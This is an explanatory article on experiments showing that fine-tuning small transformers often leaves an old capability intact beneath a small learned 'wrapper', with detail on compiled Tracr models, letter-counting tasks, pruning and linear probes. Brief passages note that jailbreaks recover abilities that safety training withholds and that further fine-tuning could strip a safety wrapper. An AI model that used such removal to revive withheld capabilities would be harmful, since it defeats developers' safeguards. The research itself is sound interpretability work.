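# Synthetic-task experiments on how fine-tuning wraps pretrained capabilities

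## What the experiments ask and how they define a capability

Fine-tuning takes a neural network that has already been trained on a large body of data and trains it further, usually on a much smaller dataset and for a narrower purpose. Developers use it to turn a general language model into an assistant, fit a model to a particular job, or discourage harmful output. Researchers use synthetic-task experiments to study what fine-tuning does inside the network. They take a small model that can do a simple, fully specified task, such as counting the letter *a* in a string, fine-tune it to do a different task, then examine its internals to see what happened to the original ability. The ability often survives almost unchanged beneath a small learned adjustment, which researchers call a wrapper.

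The word "wraps" comes from *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether fine-tuning gives a model new capabilities or only modulates the ones it has.

### Training a transformer twice

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its predictions depend on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. During training, an algorithm measures the error of each prediction against the correct answer, called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate sets the size of that shift.

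Pretraining applies this procedure to huge amounts of text, and a model acquires most of its abilities there. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, list the stages that usually follow: instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning) on examples of requests and good responses, then training on human preferences between responses, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. "Fine-tuning" loosely covers many such methods. Jain and colleagues restrict it to continued training on a smaller dataset, at a learning rate 10 to 1,000 times lower than the average rate in pretraining. This restriction reflects common practice, but it also slightly favors finding small changes, because steps that small are unlikely to move the weights far from their pretrained values.

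The models in these experiments are transformers, like today's large language models, but far smaller. A transformer converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks, or layers. Large models have from a dozen to about a hundred layers. Each block has an attention component and a feedforward component, often called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes a weighted sum of vectors derived from that token and the ones before it, with weights that depend on a learned measure of similarity. The MLP processes each position separately, passing the vector through a wide layer of simple units called neurons and then returning it to its original size. After the last block, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

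Jurafsky and Martin describe the vector at each position as a residual stream. Attention and MLP components read from the stream and add their results back into it. A quantity that an early block computes can therefore remain in the stream even when a later block adds something that changes the final answer. Anyone with access to the network can extract the vector at any depth and examine what information it holds.

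### What outward behaviour leaves open

Suppose a model could count *a*s before fine-tuning but now reports only the number of *b*s. Someone who sees only its answers cannot tell whether the mechanism for counting *a*s is gone, or whether it still runs and a later component discards or alters the result. If an unusual prompt brings back a run of correct *a* counts, the ability has survived. But even a thousand failed prompts would not show that the ability is gone, because a prompt nobody has tried might still recover it.

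A chat model that refuses dangerous requests presents the same difficulty. People regularly find jailbreaks, prompts that get such a model to produce what its safety training taught it to withhold. Jain and colleagues think jailbreaks arguably support the idea that fine-tuning promotes some capabilities and inhibits others without removing them. But people find jailbreaks one at a time, and they provide little evidence about what happened to the abilities that no prompt has yet brought out.

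Earlier work on image classifiers had shown that a fine-tuned network can score well and still rely on a cue from its original training. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues added a small box to photographs, at a position that gave away the correct label, trained networks on them, and then fine-tuned the networks on 2,500 photographs without the box. In one case, 60% of the original training images had the box. After fine-tuning, that network classified about 76% of box-free photographs correctly, but when the researchers swapped the photograph and kept the box in place, it still gave the label that matched the box 83% of the time. Larger learning rates could break this reliance, but the researchers warned that such rates were likely to distort much of what the network had learned in pretraining.

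### Three hypotheses

Jain and colleagues consider a pretrained model with several capabilities that could each handle a given prompt, such as a request for a story that a five-year-old would understand. Some of these capabilities are desirable and some are not. Developers then fine-tune the model to keep it from using an undesirable capability, and its outputs improve. The researchers ask what has changed inside the model.

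One possibility is a minimal transformation, where the old computation still runs but fine-tuning has added something small that changes its result, in the simplest case by negating it. Another is deletion, where the network no longer performs the computation. The last is amplification, where the undesirable capability remains but a different pretrained capability has become strong enough to determine the output.

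Deletion, minimal transformation and amplification could all produce the same answers on the developers' tests, but they should look different to an investigator who examines the network's internals. If fine-tuning deleted the capability, no layer should contain the old answer, and reteaching the old task should take roughly as long as teaching it to a comparable model that never knew it. If fine-tuning minimally transformed the capability, some layer should still contain the old answer, and disabling the added part should restore that answer to the output. If fine-tuning amplified another ability from pretraining, the old capability should also persist, but the investigator should find that the other ability produces the output. The result may well differ between tasks, because a model has less to learn when it can already do most of what fine-tuning demands.

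If safety training only wraps a dangerous capability, Jain and colleagues point out, a customer could accidentally remove the wrapper by fine-tuning the model on a task that seems unrelated to safety. A developer who believes the capability has been deleted may see no harm in letting customers fine-tune the model further.

### Capability as something readable inside the model

Separating deletion from disguise requires a notion of capability that does not stand or fall with the model's final answer. Jain and colleagues begin by splitting every input x into two parts. One part, x_i, identifies the task, and the other, x_d, carries the data on which to perform it. In a counting exercise, x_i might be an instruction to count *a*s and x_d the string of letters. A capability C then corresponds to a function f_C from data to correct answers, and X_C is the set of inputs whose task part calls for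 C. A model M with L layers possesses the capability C if

> for every x in X_C, there is a layer l ≤ L such that Read_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d).

Read_l is a linear readout. To obtain it, the researchers take the vectors that the model produces at layer l and train a single linear layer, on pretraining data, to convert them into answers. A linear layer can only weight the numbers in a vector and add them up, so the model itself has to have done any harder work beforehand. (The full definition also makes f_C surjective, which means that the set of possible answers contains none that f_C never gives.)

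Under this definition, a model that encodes the number of *a*s at its second layer but outputs the number of *b*s still has the capability to count *a*s.

A claim about a capability also has to specify the domain, X_C, on which it holds. Jain and colleagues draw an analogy to an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds correctly as long as the numbers fit into eight bits. With larger numbers it overflows and returns an answer that has the right form but the wrong value. It is reasonable to say that the circuit can add, but not that it can add any numbers. Similarly, a language model might recognise the sentiment of a passage in one language and fail in another.

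The definition is somewhat loose. Read literally, it lets the layer l vary from one input to the next, whereas the experiments train a separate readout for each block and measure its accuracy across many inputs. It is also fairly easy to satisfy for a task like counting. In principle, a linear readout could recover the frequency of every letter in a string from the output of an attention component that only averages the letters' vectors, and it is debatable whether such a component can count *a*s. A successful readout is therefore better evidence when other kinds of test agree with it, and Jain and colleagues use several methods because each has known pitfalls. They also call the definition idealised, since they do not expect every capability of a real model to work so perfectly, but they consider it fairly representative of the procedural tasks in their experiments.

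Other researchers use the word "capability" differently. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, complain that evaluating capabilities has become its own field without examining what it means for a model to have one. Much recent work defines capabilities by behaviour. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when a model's average score, over a range of questions and prompts, stays well above a baseline and holds up under small rewordings. It then distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can elicit, from absent ones, which the model needs explicit training to acquire. An ability that came back only after brief retraining would be hard to place in that scheme, because it needed training to return even though a linear readout might have found it all along. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026)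 examines a question much like that of Jain and colleagues, but for reinforcement learning. It classifies tasks by the probability that the model answers correctly, from reliable success to practical impossibility.

A model that always answers with the number of *a*s plus one would fail a behavioural test of counting *a*s, yet it could hardly produce those answers without computing the count. A behavioural definition is sensible for someone who wants to know what a model will do in use, but it is unsuitable here because it would record a loss as soon as the answers changed, regardless of what the model still computed internally.

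### Relevance and the wrapper

Fine-tuning may affect a capability differently depending on how useful it is for the new task. Jain and colleagues think a model pretrained on a very large corpus probably has at least some capability relevant to a later task, because the corpus probably overlaps with the task. In their second definition, they grade how useful a capability is for the new task.

Fine-tuning examples are a sample, sometimes a skewed one, of the cases the task covers. P_FT denotes the full distribution of those cases, and P_FT,E denotes the narrower distribution from which the training examples come. Suppose that fine-tuning on a dataset much smaller than the pretraining set can turn f_C into g ∘ f_C, which computes f_C and then applies a further function g to the result, and that g ∘ f_C gives the correct output for everything in P_FT,E. The capability C is strongly relevant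 to the task if g ∘ f_C is also correct for everything in P_FT, and weakly relevant otherwise.

Jain and colleagues illustrate this with the task of continuing a passage in keeping with its narrative. Recognising the passage's sentiment is strongly relevant, because a fitting continuation depends on it. Spotting negation words such as "not" is weakly relevant, because they often go with a negative sentiment and a model that relies on them will get many examples right. But when a review begins by calling a film "definitely not bad", that model continues with a complaint that films like this waste resources. A model that recognises the sentiment might criticise the thin characters, but it goes on to praise the twists and the action.

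Suppose the old capability is counting *a*s, the new task is counting *b*s, and every string in the fine-tuning data contains exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model can then get every training example right with g(n) = n + 1. For a string with four *a*s and five *b*s, f_C gives 4 and g turns it into 5. For a string with four *a*s and nine *b*s, g still gives 5, but the correct answer is 9. No other g would fix this, because g receives only the number of *a*s, which doesn't determine the number of *b*s outside the fine-tuning data. Counting *a*s is therefore weakly relevant to counting *b*s. The constant difference of one is a spurious correlation, a regularity that researchers plant in the fine-tuning data so that adjusting the old capability is enough to get the right answer there.

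The function g is the wrapper, and g applied to the old capability gives a wrapped capability. The definition of relevance does not limit the size of g or confine it to one part of the network, so changes to half the weights could satisfy it. Jain and colleagues use the word "wrapper" when they can identify specific components, such as neurons or layers in the latter half of the model, that seem to implement g. It is therefore an experimental finding that wrappers are small and localised. The researchers call a capability "revived" if removing the wrapper, or training the model to forget it, restores good performance on the pretraining task.

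### Why the tasks are artificial

Nobody knows enough about a large language model to apply these definitions to it. Doing so would require a list of the model's capabilities, the correct output of each over its whole domain, and a record of what the training data contained. Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are public, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to Jurafsky and Martin. They add that outsiders don't know the details of how proprietary models are trained. If a large model gives a surprising answer after fine-tuning, it may have acquired a new ability, or it may have had the ability since pretraining without anyone noticing.

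Researchers who design an artificial task know f_C exactly, so they can compute the right answer for any string. They can also choose how often each task appears in pretraining, and make a pretrained capability strongly or weakly relevant by changing the fine-tuning data. Jain and colleagues use two kinds of small transformer. One kind has weights that a program writes directly to carry out a known algorithm, and the other learns its tasks by training on strings from an artificial grammar. The planted regularity has to be simple because the method depends on networks tending to exploit an easy cue before a harder one.

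Counting letters is very different from writing stories or refusing to help with a crime, and the researchers acknowledge this. They say the purpose of such work is to develop concrete hypotheses that can guide experiments on language models, not to explain why large models succeed.

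## Building models whose abilities are known in advance

Jain and colleagues use two kinds of small transformer with different strengths. In a compiled model, the source code specifies every step of the computation. A grammar-trained model is closer to a real language model because it learns its own method from examples. The researchers know which task it learned and can control how much they train it on that task, but they don't know exactly how it does the task. They use letter counting in both setups to compare a compiled ability with a learned one.

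### RASP and Tracr

The compiled models begin as programs in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A RASP program operates on sequences as long as its input, starting with `tokens` and `indices`. For the input "hello", `tokens` holds the five letters and `indices` holds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Some operations change each entry separately. For example, `indices + 1` gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Such operations correspond to a transformer's MLPs, which also process each position separately.

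A program combines information from different positions using `select` and `aggregate`. `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a condition, such as equality. For each query, it marks every position whose key meets the condition. `aggregate` then averages a sequence of values over the marked positions. Together, the two operations correspond roughly to one attention head, the part of an attention component that computes a single pattern of weights. Another operation, `selector_width`, counts the marked positions for each query. Applied to `select(tokens, tokens, ==)`, it turns "hello" into 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, because *l* occurs twice.

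Weiss and colleagues could work out from a program how many layers and heads a transformer would need to run it, but they still had to train the transformer. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) presented Tracr, a compiler that turns such a program into a transformer's weights without training.

Tracr first turns the program into a graph of operations and lists the values each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are finite. It then translates each operation into an MLP or an attention head and arranges these in layers so that each comes after those it depends on. Every variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of all other variables, and keeps them throughout the network. Finally, Tracr assembles the weight matrices. The resulting model is easy to inspect because anyone can read a variable directly from its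 directions. Lindner and colleagues call this layout unrealistic, because real models compress their information and probably reuse the same dimensions for several purposes.

### The counting program

The program that counts *a*s has five lines. With simpler variable names, they are:

1. `is_a = (tokens == "a")` puts a 1 wherever the letter is *a* and a 0 everywhere else.
2. `marks = select(is_a, indices, ==)` compares those 0s and 1s with the position numbers. The position with index 1 marks all the *a*s, the position with index 0 marks all the other letters, and later positions mark nothing.
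3. `count = selector_width(marks)` counts the marks for each position, so the number of *a*s appears at index 1.
4. `same = select(indices, indices, ==)` makes each position mark only itself.
5. `output = aggregate(same, count)` copies each position's count to the output unchanged.

The second line is the odd one, since it compares a yes-or-no flag with a position number. It works because "yes" and the second position both have the value 1. For the string *b a a c a*, the program computes:

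| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | b | a | a | c | a |
| `is_a` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions marked | 0, 3 | 1, 2, 4 | none | none | none |
| `count` | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attention computes averages, so it cannot count directly. Tracr therefore adds an extra token to the start of every input. An attention head spreads its weight evenly over the start token and the *w* marked positions, so the start token gets 1/(1 + *w*) of the weight. The next MLP inverts that share and subtracts one to recover *w*. In the example, the start token gets a quarter of the weight at index 1, so the MLP computes 4 − 1 = 3, which is the correct count.

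The compiled model has three blocks, each with a single attention head followed by a two-layer MLP. It has no normalisation layers, which real transformers use to keep their vectors at a steady scale. Judging by Tracr's rules, the first block leaves its attention head unused and computes `is_a` in its MLP, the second block does the counting, and attention in the third block copies the result. The attention patterns that Jain and colleagues plot for the compiled model are consistent with this, as the second token attends to the *a*s in the second block. If fine-tuning replaced this mechanism with one for counting *b*s, the second block's attention pattern should change.

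### The fifth-largest letter

Jain and colleagues compiled a second program to find the fifth-largest letter in a string, where *a* is larger than *b*, *b* is larger than *c*, and so on. For each letter, `select(tokens, tokens, <)` marks the letters in the string that come earlier in the alphabet. `selector_width` counts them, and a comparison with 4 finds the letter with exactly four before it. The program then uses the flag-and-index trick again to move that letter to index 1. In one of their examples, the string contains *b, d, a, f, h, m, x, p, q* and *n*, and the answer is *h*, because only *a*, *b*, *d* and *f* come before it in the alphabet.

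This program also takes three blocks. The first ranks the letters and the third reads out the chosen one. Fine-tuning then trains the model to return the letter at a different rank. The researchers can add a regularity here too, by choosing strings in which the new answer is always, say, the letter that follows the old answer in the alphabet. A model could then keep finding the fifth-largest letter and return the next letter of the alphabet.

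### Making a compiled model trainable

The fine-tuning strings for the compiled models are random letters, each equally likely. The counting task uses the first nine letters of the alphabet and allows repeats. The ranking task uses all 26 letters without repeats, which avoids ties.

Most weights in a Tracr-compiled model are zero, which often makes training unstable, with sudden spikes in the gradient (the quantity that determines which way training moves each weight). Jain and colleagues therefore add a little random noise from the normal distribution N(0, 0.001) to every weight before fine-tuning. They say this reduces the spikes without making the compiled model less accurate. They also use stochastic gradient descent with momentum, because the spikes are worse with optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight. They fine-tune for 10,000 steps, with 96 strings per step.

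Once training begins, a compiled model may no longer work the way its source code specifies. Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting model into a smaller residual stream by freezing its original weights and training only a matrix that mapped between the two streams. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. It seemed to have switched to a different way of encoding each letter's target position. Fine-tuning can change every weight, so researchers have to examine the model's internals again afterwards.

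### Generating text from a grammar

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for rewriting symbols. Some symbols are hidden and stand for larger units, as "noun phrase" does in English grammar. The others are the visible letters of the finished text. Attaching a probability to each rule makes the grammar probabilistic, so that it defines the probability of every possible string (*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, 2025).

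Jain and colleagues adapted their rules from a family of seven-level grammars that Allen-Zhu and Li designed in *Physics of Language Models* (2023). Generation starts from a single root symbol. At each level, a randomly chosen rule replaces each symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down, until only visible symbols remain. In one of these grammars, the hidden symbol 10 can become 8 9 9. If the 8 then becomes 1 2, the first 9 becomes 3 3 and the second 9 becomes 1 2 1, the 10 produces 1 2 3 3 1 2 1 in the final string. Six rounds of rewriting can produce up to 3⁶ = 729 symbols.

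Jain and colleagues use the letters *a*, *b* and *c* as visible symbols and give each applicable rule a probability of 0.5. They take a random stretch of 250 letters from each string to avoid overrepresenting the letters that tend to open a string.

Allen-Zhu and Li wanted text in which distant parts depend on each other and a short stretch can be ambiguous. They trained GPT-2-style models on such strings without showing them the grammar's hidden symbols, and found that a linear probe could recover those symbols almost perfectly from the models' internal vectors. This gives some support for using linear readouts on grammar-trained models. But a model can count letters without parsing, so in the counting experiments the grammar mostly supplies language-like text.

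### Prompts and tasks

Each training example begins with a start marker, a token for the type of task, and two operands that specify the details. The 250 letters come next, with a marker on either side, followed by a marker showing where the answer begins, the answer, and an end marker. To request a count of the *a*s in the last 40 letters, the researchers combine the counting token with the operands *a* and 40. In Jain and colleagues' sample prompt, the correct answer is 15.

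Pretraining covers five types of task:

| Task | Operands | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | *a*, 40 | Number of *a*s in the last 40 positions |
| Count a sequence | *aa*, 40 | Number of times *aa* occurs in the last 40 positions |
| Locate a letter | *a*, 6 | Position of the sixth *a*, measured from the end of the text |
| Locate a sequence | *aa*, 6 | Position of the sixth *aa*, measured from the end of the text |
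| Read a position | none, 40 | The letter 40 positions before the end |

The opening tokens of each prompt correspond to the task identifier x_i in the definition of a capability, and the text corresponds to the data x_d. Because every prompt names its task, the same text can have different correct answers without making the training data contradictory. Fine-tuning uses only one task with one letter. The researchers study two cases, counting a letter (the Counter task) and locating its sixth occurrence (the Indexer task).

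The model is minGPT, Andrej Karpathy's compact implementation of GPT. It has 6 blocks with 6 attention heads each, represents every token as a vector of 192 numbers, and has close to 3 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li trained considerably bigger models, with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and report that much smaller transformers could not learn their hardest grammar well. Jain and colleagues' small model may therefore have learned its text imperfectly, but this matters little for counting.

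During pretraining, the model learned to predict each next token, using newly generated examples throughout. The researchers pretrained versions for 10,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 steps with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. They then fine-tuned the model only on the chosen task for 10,000 steps, with 96 examples per step.

### How much practice the model gets

The sampling prior specifies how often each letter appears as the operand in pretraining. Jain and colleagues draw the type of task uniformly and then draw the letter with unequal probabilities. They trained models with five different priors and concentrate on three:

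| Prior | *a* | *b* | *c* | Share of all pretraining examples that ask for a count of *b*s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Medium | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 in 50 |
| High | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | about 1 in 17 |

The last column follows from the five equally likely task types. The other two priors are 0.99/0.01/0 and 0.7/0.2/0.1. The prior affects only what the prompts request, so the text given to a model with the low prior still contains plenty of *b*s and *c*s.

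When the researchers later fine-tune the model to count *b*s, the prior determines which pretrained capabilities it can draw on. With the high prior, the model was pretrained on many examples of counting *b*s, so it should already have a strongly relevant capability. With the low prior, it saw very few of these examples and was mostly trained to count *a*s, which is at most weakly relevant to the new task. But because the low prior isn't zero, a model that quickly learns to count *b*s may be building on the few examples it saw, which makes it hard to say that the ability is entirely new.

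Compiled models have no such control because they have no pretraining data. They start with only the compiled ability, so any other ability has to come from fine-tuning.

### The planted correlation

In the counting task, strings with the planted correlation have exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model can either count the *b*s or use the shortcut of counting the *a*s and adding one. The researchers make these strings by adding extra *b*s to text from the grammar. Both methods correctly give 5 for four *a*s and five *b*s, but for four *a*s and two *b*s the shortcut still gives 5 instead of 2.

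If every fine-tuning string has the planted difference, counting *a*s and adding one gets the same loss as counting *b*s, so the data doesn't favour the correct method. The researchers set the probability that a fine-tuning string has the difference, which they call C_Tr, to 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. At 0, the *a*-counting shortcut is useless. At 0.8, it gets about four strings in five right, and the errors on the rest push the model towards counting *b*s.

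A matching quantity for the test strings, C_Te, is either 0 or 1. A model that counts *b*s should do well on both test sets, while one that relies on the number of *a*s should do well when C_Te is 1 and badly when it is 0.

Adding *b*s to the text might also change which answers are common, and a model could then improve just by guessing the frequent ones. Jain and colleagues checked that the correct answers were distributed similarly with and without the correlation. For the Indexer task, they put the sixth *b* a fixed distance from the sixth *a*, so a model can find the *a* and add that distance to its position.

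### Learning rates

In the main text, Jain and colleagues define their medium fine-tuning rate as one tenth of the average pretraining rate and their small rate as one hundredth of it. Their appendix gives absolute values:

| Label | Compiled models | Grammar-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Medium | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Small | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Very small | 10⁻⁴ | not used |

These are maximum learning rates. The rate rises to its maximum over the first fifth of fine-tuning, then falls along a cosine curve to 1% of the maximum.

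The learning-rate labels mean different things in the two columns. A compiled model has no pretraining rate to compare with, so the researchers based its labels on the usual rates for stochastic gradient descent. AdamW rescales its steps, so a rate of 10⁻⁴ has a different effect with AdamW than with stochastic gradient descent.

For the grammar-trained models, the two descriptions agree only if the average pretraining learning rate was 10⁻⁴. The appendix gives a pretraining rate of 10⁻³, also with a warm-up and a cosine schedule. If that was the maximum and the rate fell close to zero by the end, the average was about 5 × 10⁻⁴, and the medium and small rates were about 50 and 500 times lower than the average, rather than 10 and 100 times. The absolute values are therefore the better ones to use for rebuilding the experiment.

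On either reading, the medium and small rates fall within the researchers' range for fine-tuning, which is 10 to 1,000 times below the pretraining average. The large rate of 10⁻⁴ is outside that range because it is at most about five times lower than the average. Damage to an old ability at the large rate would therefore be little evidence about fine-tuning as they define it.

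## Finding the wrapper inside the fine-tuned model

Jain and colleagues score their fine-tuned models' answers, set parts of the networks to zero, train linear probes on their internal vectors, and plot where attention goes in the compiled models. Each of these four methods can mislead in a different way.

### Answers with and without the planted correlation

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the compiled *a*-counter to count *b*s at a learning rate of 0.001, using only strings with one more *b* than *a*. The fine-tuned model then gave the right number of *b*s for 94.3% of test strings with that difference, but for only 2.2% of other test strings. A model that counted *a*s and added one would score about the same.

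The model relied on the shortcut even when only half of the fine-tuning strings contained the planted difference, scoring 90.9% on correlated strings and 2.3% on uncorrelated ones. When none of them contained it, the model got 27.2% of uncorrelated strings right and had mostly stopped giving the number of *a*s. At this learning rate, 10,000 steps were enough to adjust the old count but not to build a new one. At ten times the rate, the model learned to count *b*s, reaching 98.8% on uncorrelated strings when its training data contained no shortcut.

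In the grammar-trained models, the outcome also depends on the sampling prior, which sets how often the model was trained to count *b*s in pretraining. The models below were pretrained for 200,000 steps, then fine-tuned for 10,000 steps at the small learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The last three columns give accuracy in percent.

| Prior for *b* | Fine-tuning strings with the difference | Counting *b*s, difference present | Counting *b*s, difference absent | Counting *a*s, difference absent |
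|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 99.7 | 8.9 | 15.1 |
| Low | 100% | 99.9 | 0 | 2.3 |
| High | 80% | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100 |
| High | 100% | 100 | 73.9 | 97.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the low-prior model counted *a*s perfectly and *b*s with 27.1% accuracy. Afterwards it succeeded only on strings where the planted difference held, and anyone who saw only its answers would have thought it had lost the ability to count *a*s. The high-prior model could already count both letters almost perfectly, and it kept both abilities as long as some fine-tuning strings broke the pattern. When none did, it relied more on the shortcut, and at the medium rate of 10⁻⁵ its accuracy on uncorrelated strings fell to 19.6%. So a strongly relevant capability only partly protects a model against a perfect shortcut.

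A model with a low prior can still learn not to rely on the shortcut. At the medium rate, with the difference in 80% of the strings, the low-prior model scored 6.1% on uncorrelated strings after 1,000 steps but 85.7% after 10,000. It seems to have used the shortcut at first and then learned to count *b*s from the exceptions. The Indexer task, where the model locates the sixth *b*, showed a similar contrast at the small rate with full correlation, with scores of 95.6% with the planted offset and 4.5% without it.

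These scores show that the model isn't counting *b*s, but they don't quite show that it is counting *a*s, because it could be counting *c*s instead. The grammar has only three letters and the prompts ask about a window of 40, so if *b*s outnumber *a*s by one in that window, the number of *c*s is 39 minus twice the number of *a*s and also determines the answer. This is unlikely, since a model with the low prior had no practice at counting *c*s, but ruling it out requires examining the model's internals. The most direct behavioural test would have been how often the model answered with the number of *a*s plus one on uncorrelated strings, but the published scores don't include this.

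### Removing the adjustment

If the new answer is the old count plus a small adjustment, removing the adjustment should restore the old count. Jain and colleagues look for the adjustment by pruning, which means setting chosen weights to zero. They run the fine-tuned model on the old task, measure its loss against the correct number of *a*s, and compute the gradient of that loss for every weight. They then multiply each weight by its gradient, set the weights with the largest products to zero, and test the model again without further training.

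Lubana and Dick (2020), in *A Gradient Flow Framework For Analyzing Network Pruning*, set out the reasoning behind this kind of rule. If Θ stands for all the weights, Θ_p for the ones removed and g for the gradient of the loss L, then

> L(Θ − Θ_p) − L(Θ) ≈ −Θ_pᵀ g.

If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is 0.2, setting the weight to zero should lower the loss by about 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The weights with the largest positive products are therefore the ones estimated to harm the old task most. This estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly as the weight goes to zero, and that removing one weight does not alter the effect of removing another. It is used only to choose which weights to remove, and the evidence comes from the accuracy measured afterward.

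In the grammar-trained models, the researchers pruned neurons, defined as whole rows of a weight matrix. With a low prior and a small fine-tuning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored performance on counting *a*s and correspondingly reduced performance on counting *b*s. A model of this size has about 10,000 such rows in minGPT's standard layout, so 15 is roughly 0.15% of them. In the compiled model, removing a single weight raised accuracy on counting *a*s by over 60%, presumably in percentage points, since the model got few right beforehand.

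Removing the neurons restored the old count and reduced performance on the new task, which suggests that those neurons were turning one answer into the other. If fine-tuning had built a separate mechanism for *b*s and only switched off the one for *a*s, it should be possible to restore the old count and leave the new mechanism intact. (In the grammar-trained models, the prompt still specifies which letter to count.)

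### Finding an ability or creating one

An obvious objection is that the pruning rule itself selects for performance on the old task. The choice of what to remove is based on the correct number of *a*s, so at least some improvement on that task would be expected.

Pruning a model to find an ability can partly create that ability. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, searched the pretrained language model BERT for smaller networks that could do linguistic tasks, then ran the same search on copies with randomly reset weights. For dependency parsing, which identifies how the words in a sentence relate to each other, the score was 86.9 with the pretrained weights and 39.8 with all weights reset. For labelling parts of speech, the gap was smaller, at 93.4 and 71.5. A good score after pruning therefore means little without a comparison score from the same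 search on a network that never had the ability.

Jain and colleagues make the strong reply that very few neurons are needed. Cao and colleagues optimised a mask over the whole network while training a new output classifier, whereas the counting experiments involve one selection and no training. Cao and colleagues measure a probe's complexity by the number of bits needed to transmit it, and by that measure picking 15 rows out of 10,000 takes about 160 bits. That is very little room to encode a counting procedure that works on new 250-letter strings, but plenty to switch between procedures the network already contains. A single weight provides even less room.

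Their results also include something close to a control, although they don't present it as one. In the compiled model, removing one weight brought the large gain only if the fine-tuning data had the planted correlation. The rule, the architecture and the original program were the same in the other models, so the rule evidently can't produce a counter of *a*s from every network it is applied to. The evidence from the grammar-trained models is weaker. At the small learning rate, pruning recovered the old count whether or not the data had the correlation, perhaps because such small steps can't do much more than adjust what is already there. We therefore can't use this comparison to distinguish between the two explanations.

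The compiled model's score after pruning is also unlikely to come from giving one common answer to everything. The researchers plotted the distribution of its answers and found that it still gave a range of counts. The sample printed in the paper has 46 letters, and in random strings of that length, with nine equally likely letters, the most common number of *a*s is correct less than a fifth of the time, so a constant answer could hardly account for a gain of 60 points.

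The pruning rule selects weights for their effect on the loss, regardless of how far fine-tuning moved them, so these results don't prove that fine-tuning put the harmful weights there. This hardly matters in a compiled model, because most weights started at almost exactly zero and pruning returns them to that value. But in a grammar-trained model, zeroing a row also removes whatever pretraining had stored in it. Resetting the selected rows to their pretrained values would have tested more cleanly whether the change made in fine-tuning is small and localised.

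### Reading the old count from each block

Pruning changes the network, so Jain and colleagues also use linear probes, which leave the model's weights fixed. For each of the six blocks in a grammar-trained model, they take the vector at the answer position and train a single linear layer to predict the count from it. They train each probe for 4,000 steps on newly generated strings. The test strings must lack the planted difference, because if every string had one more *b* than *a*, a probe could find the number of *b*s and subtract one.

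After fine-tuning, a probe could still recover the number of *a*s in most settings, and its accuracy changed from block to block much as it did in the pretrained model. The count was best preserved at the small learning rate. In the main experiments, accuracy dropped only for models with a low prior fine-tuned at the medium rate, so the wrapper account needs qualifying for those models. In the appendix, accuracy dropped further at the large rate, which is outside the usual range for fine-tuning.

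When more of the fine-tuning strings had the planted correlation, the probes read the number of *a*s better and, in models with 50,000 steps of pretraining, read the number of *b*s worse. This is expected if the shortcut depended on the old count. Fine-tuning tended to preserve the count when reusing it helped with the training data, and could more easily overwrite it when it was useless.

### What a probe can find in any network

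A probe is a trained classifier, so its accuracy may partly reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network represents. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) gives the usual argument for linear probes, which is that a more complex probe may infer features that the network doesn't use. But even a linear layer can sometimes extract accurate answers from an untrained network. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) took transformers with random weights and trained only the final matrix that converts vectors into answers, which amounts to a linear readout of the last layer. Accuracy was 92.3% on judging whether parentheses were balanced, but only 17.7% on looking up a value earlier in the input and 27.3% on adding ten-digit numbers.

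Letter counts might well be easy to probe for, since simple averaging preserves letter frequencies. The published baseline for the counting probes is the pretrained model, which shows how much fine-tuning removed but not how much a probe could recover from an untrained network. A model pretrained without any prompts about *a*s would have been a better control.

The results for *b* partly fill this gap. In low-prior models fine-tuned at the small rate, probes read the number of *b*s poorly but could still read the number of *a*s easily. If averaging alone made every letter's frequency available, both counts should have been equally readable. So the probes seem to have detected something the models had learned about *a*s in particular.

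### Information that the model does not use

A model may learn to compute a count and still not use it in its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a vector can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never accesses. The residual stream is a likely place to find such information.

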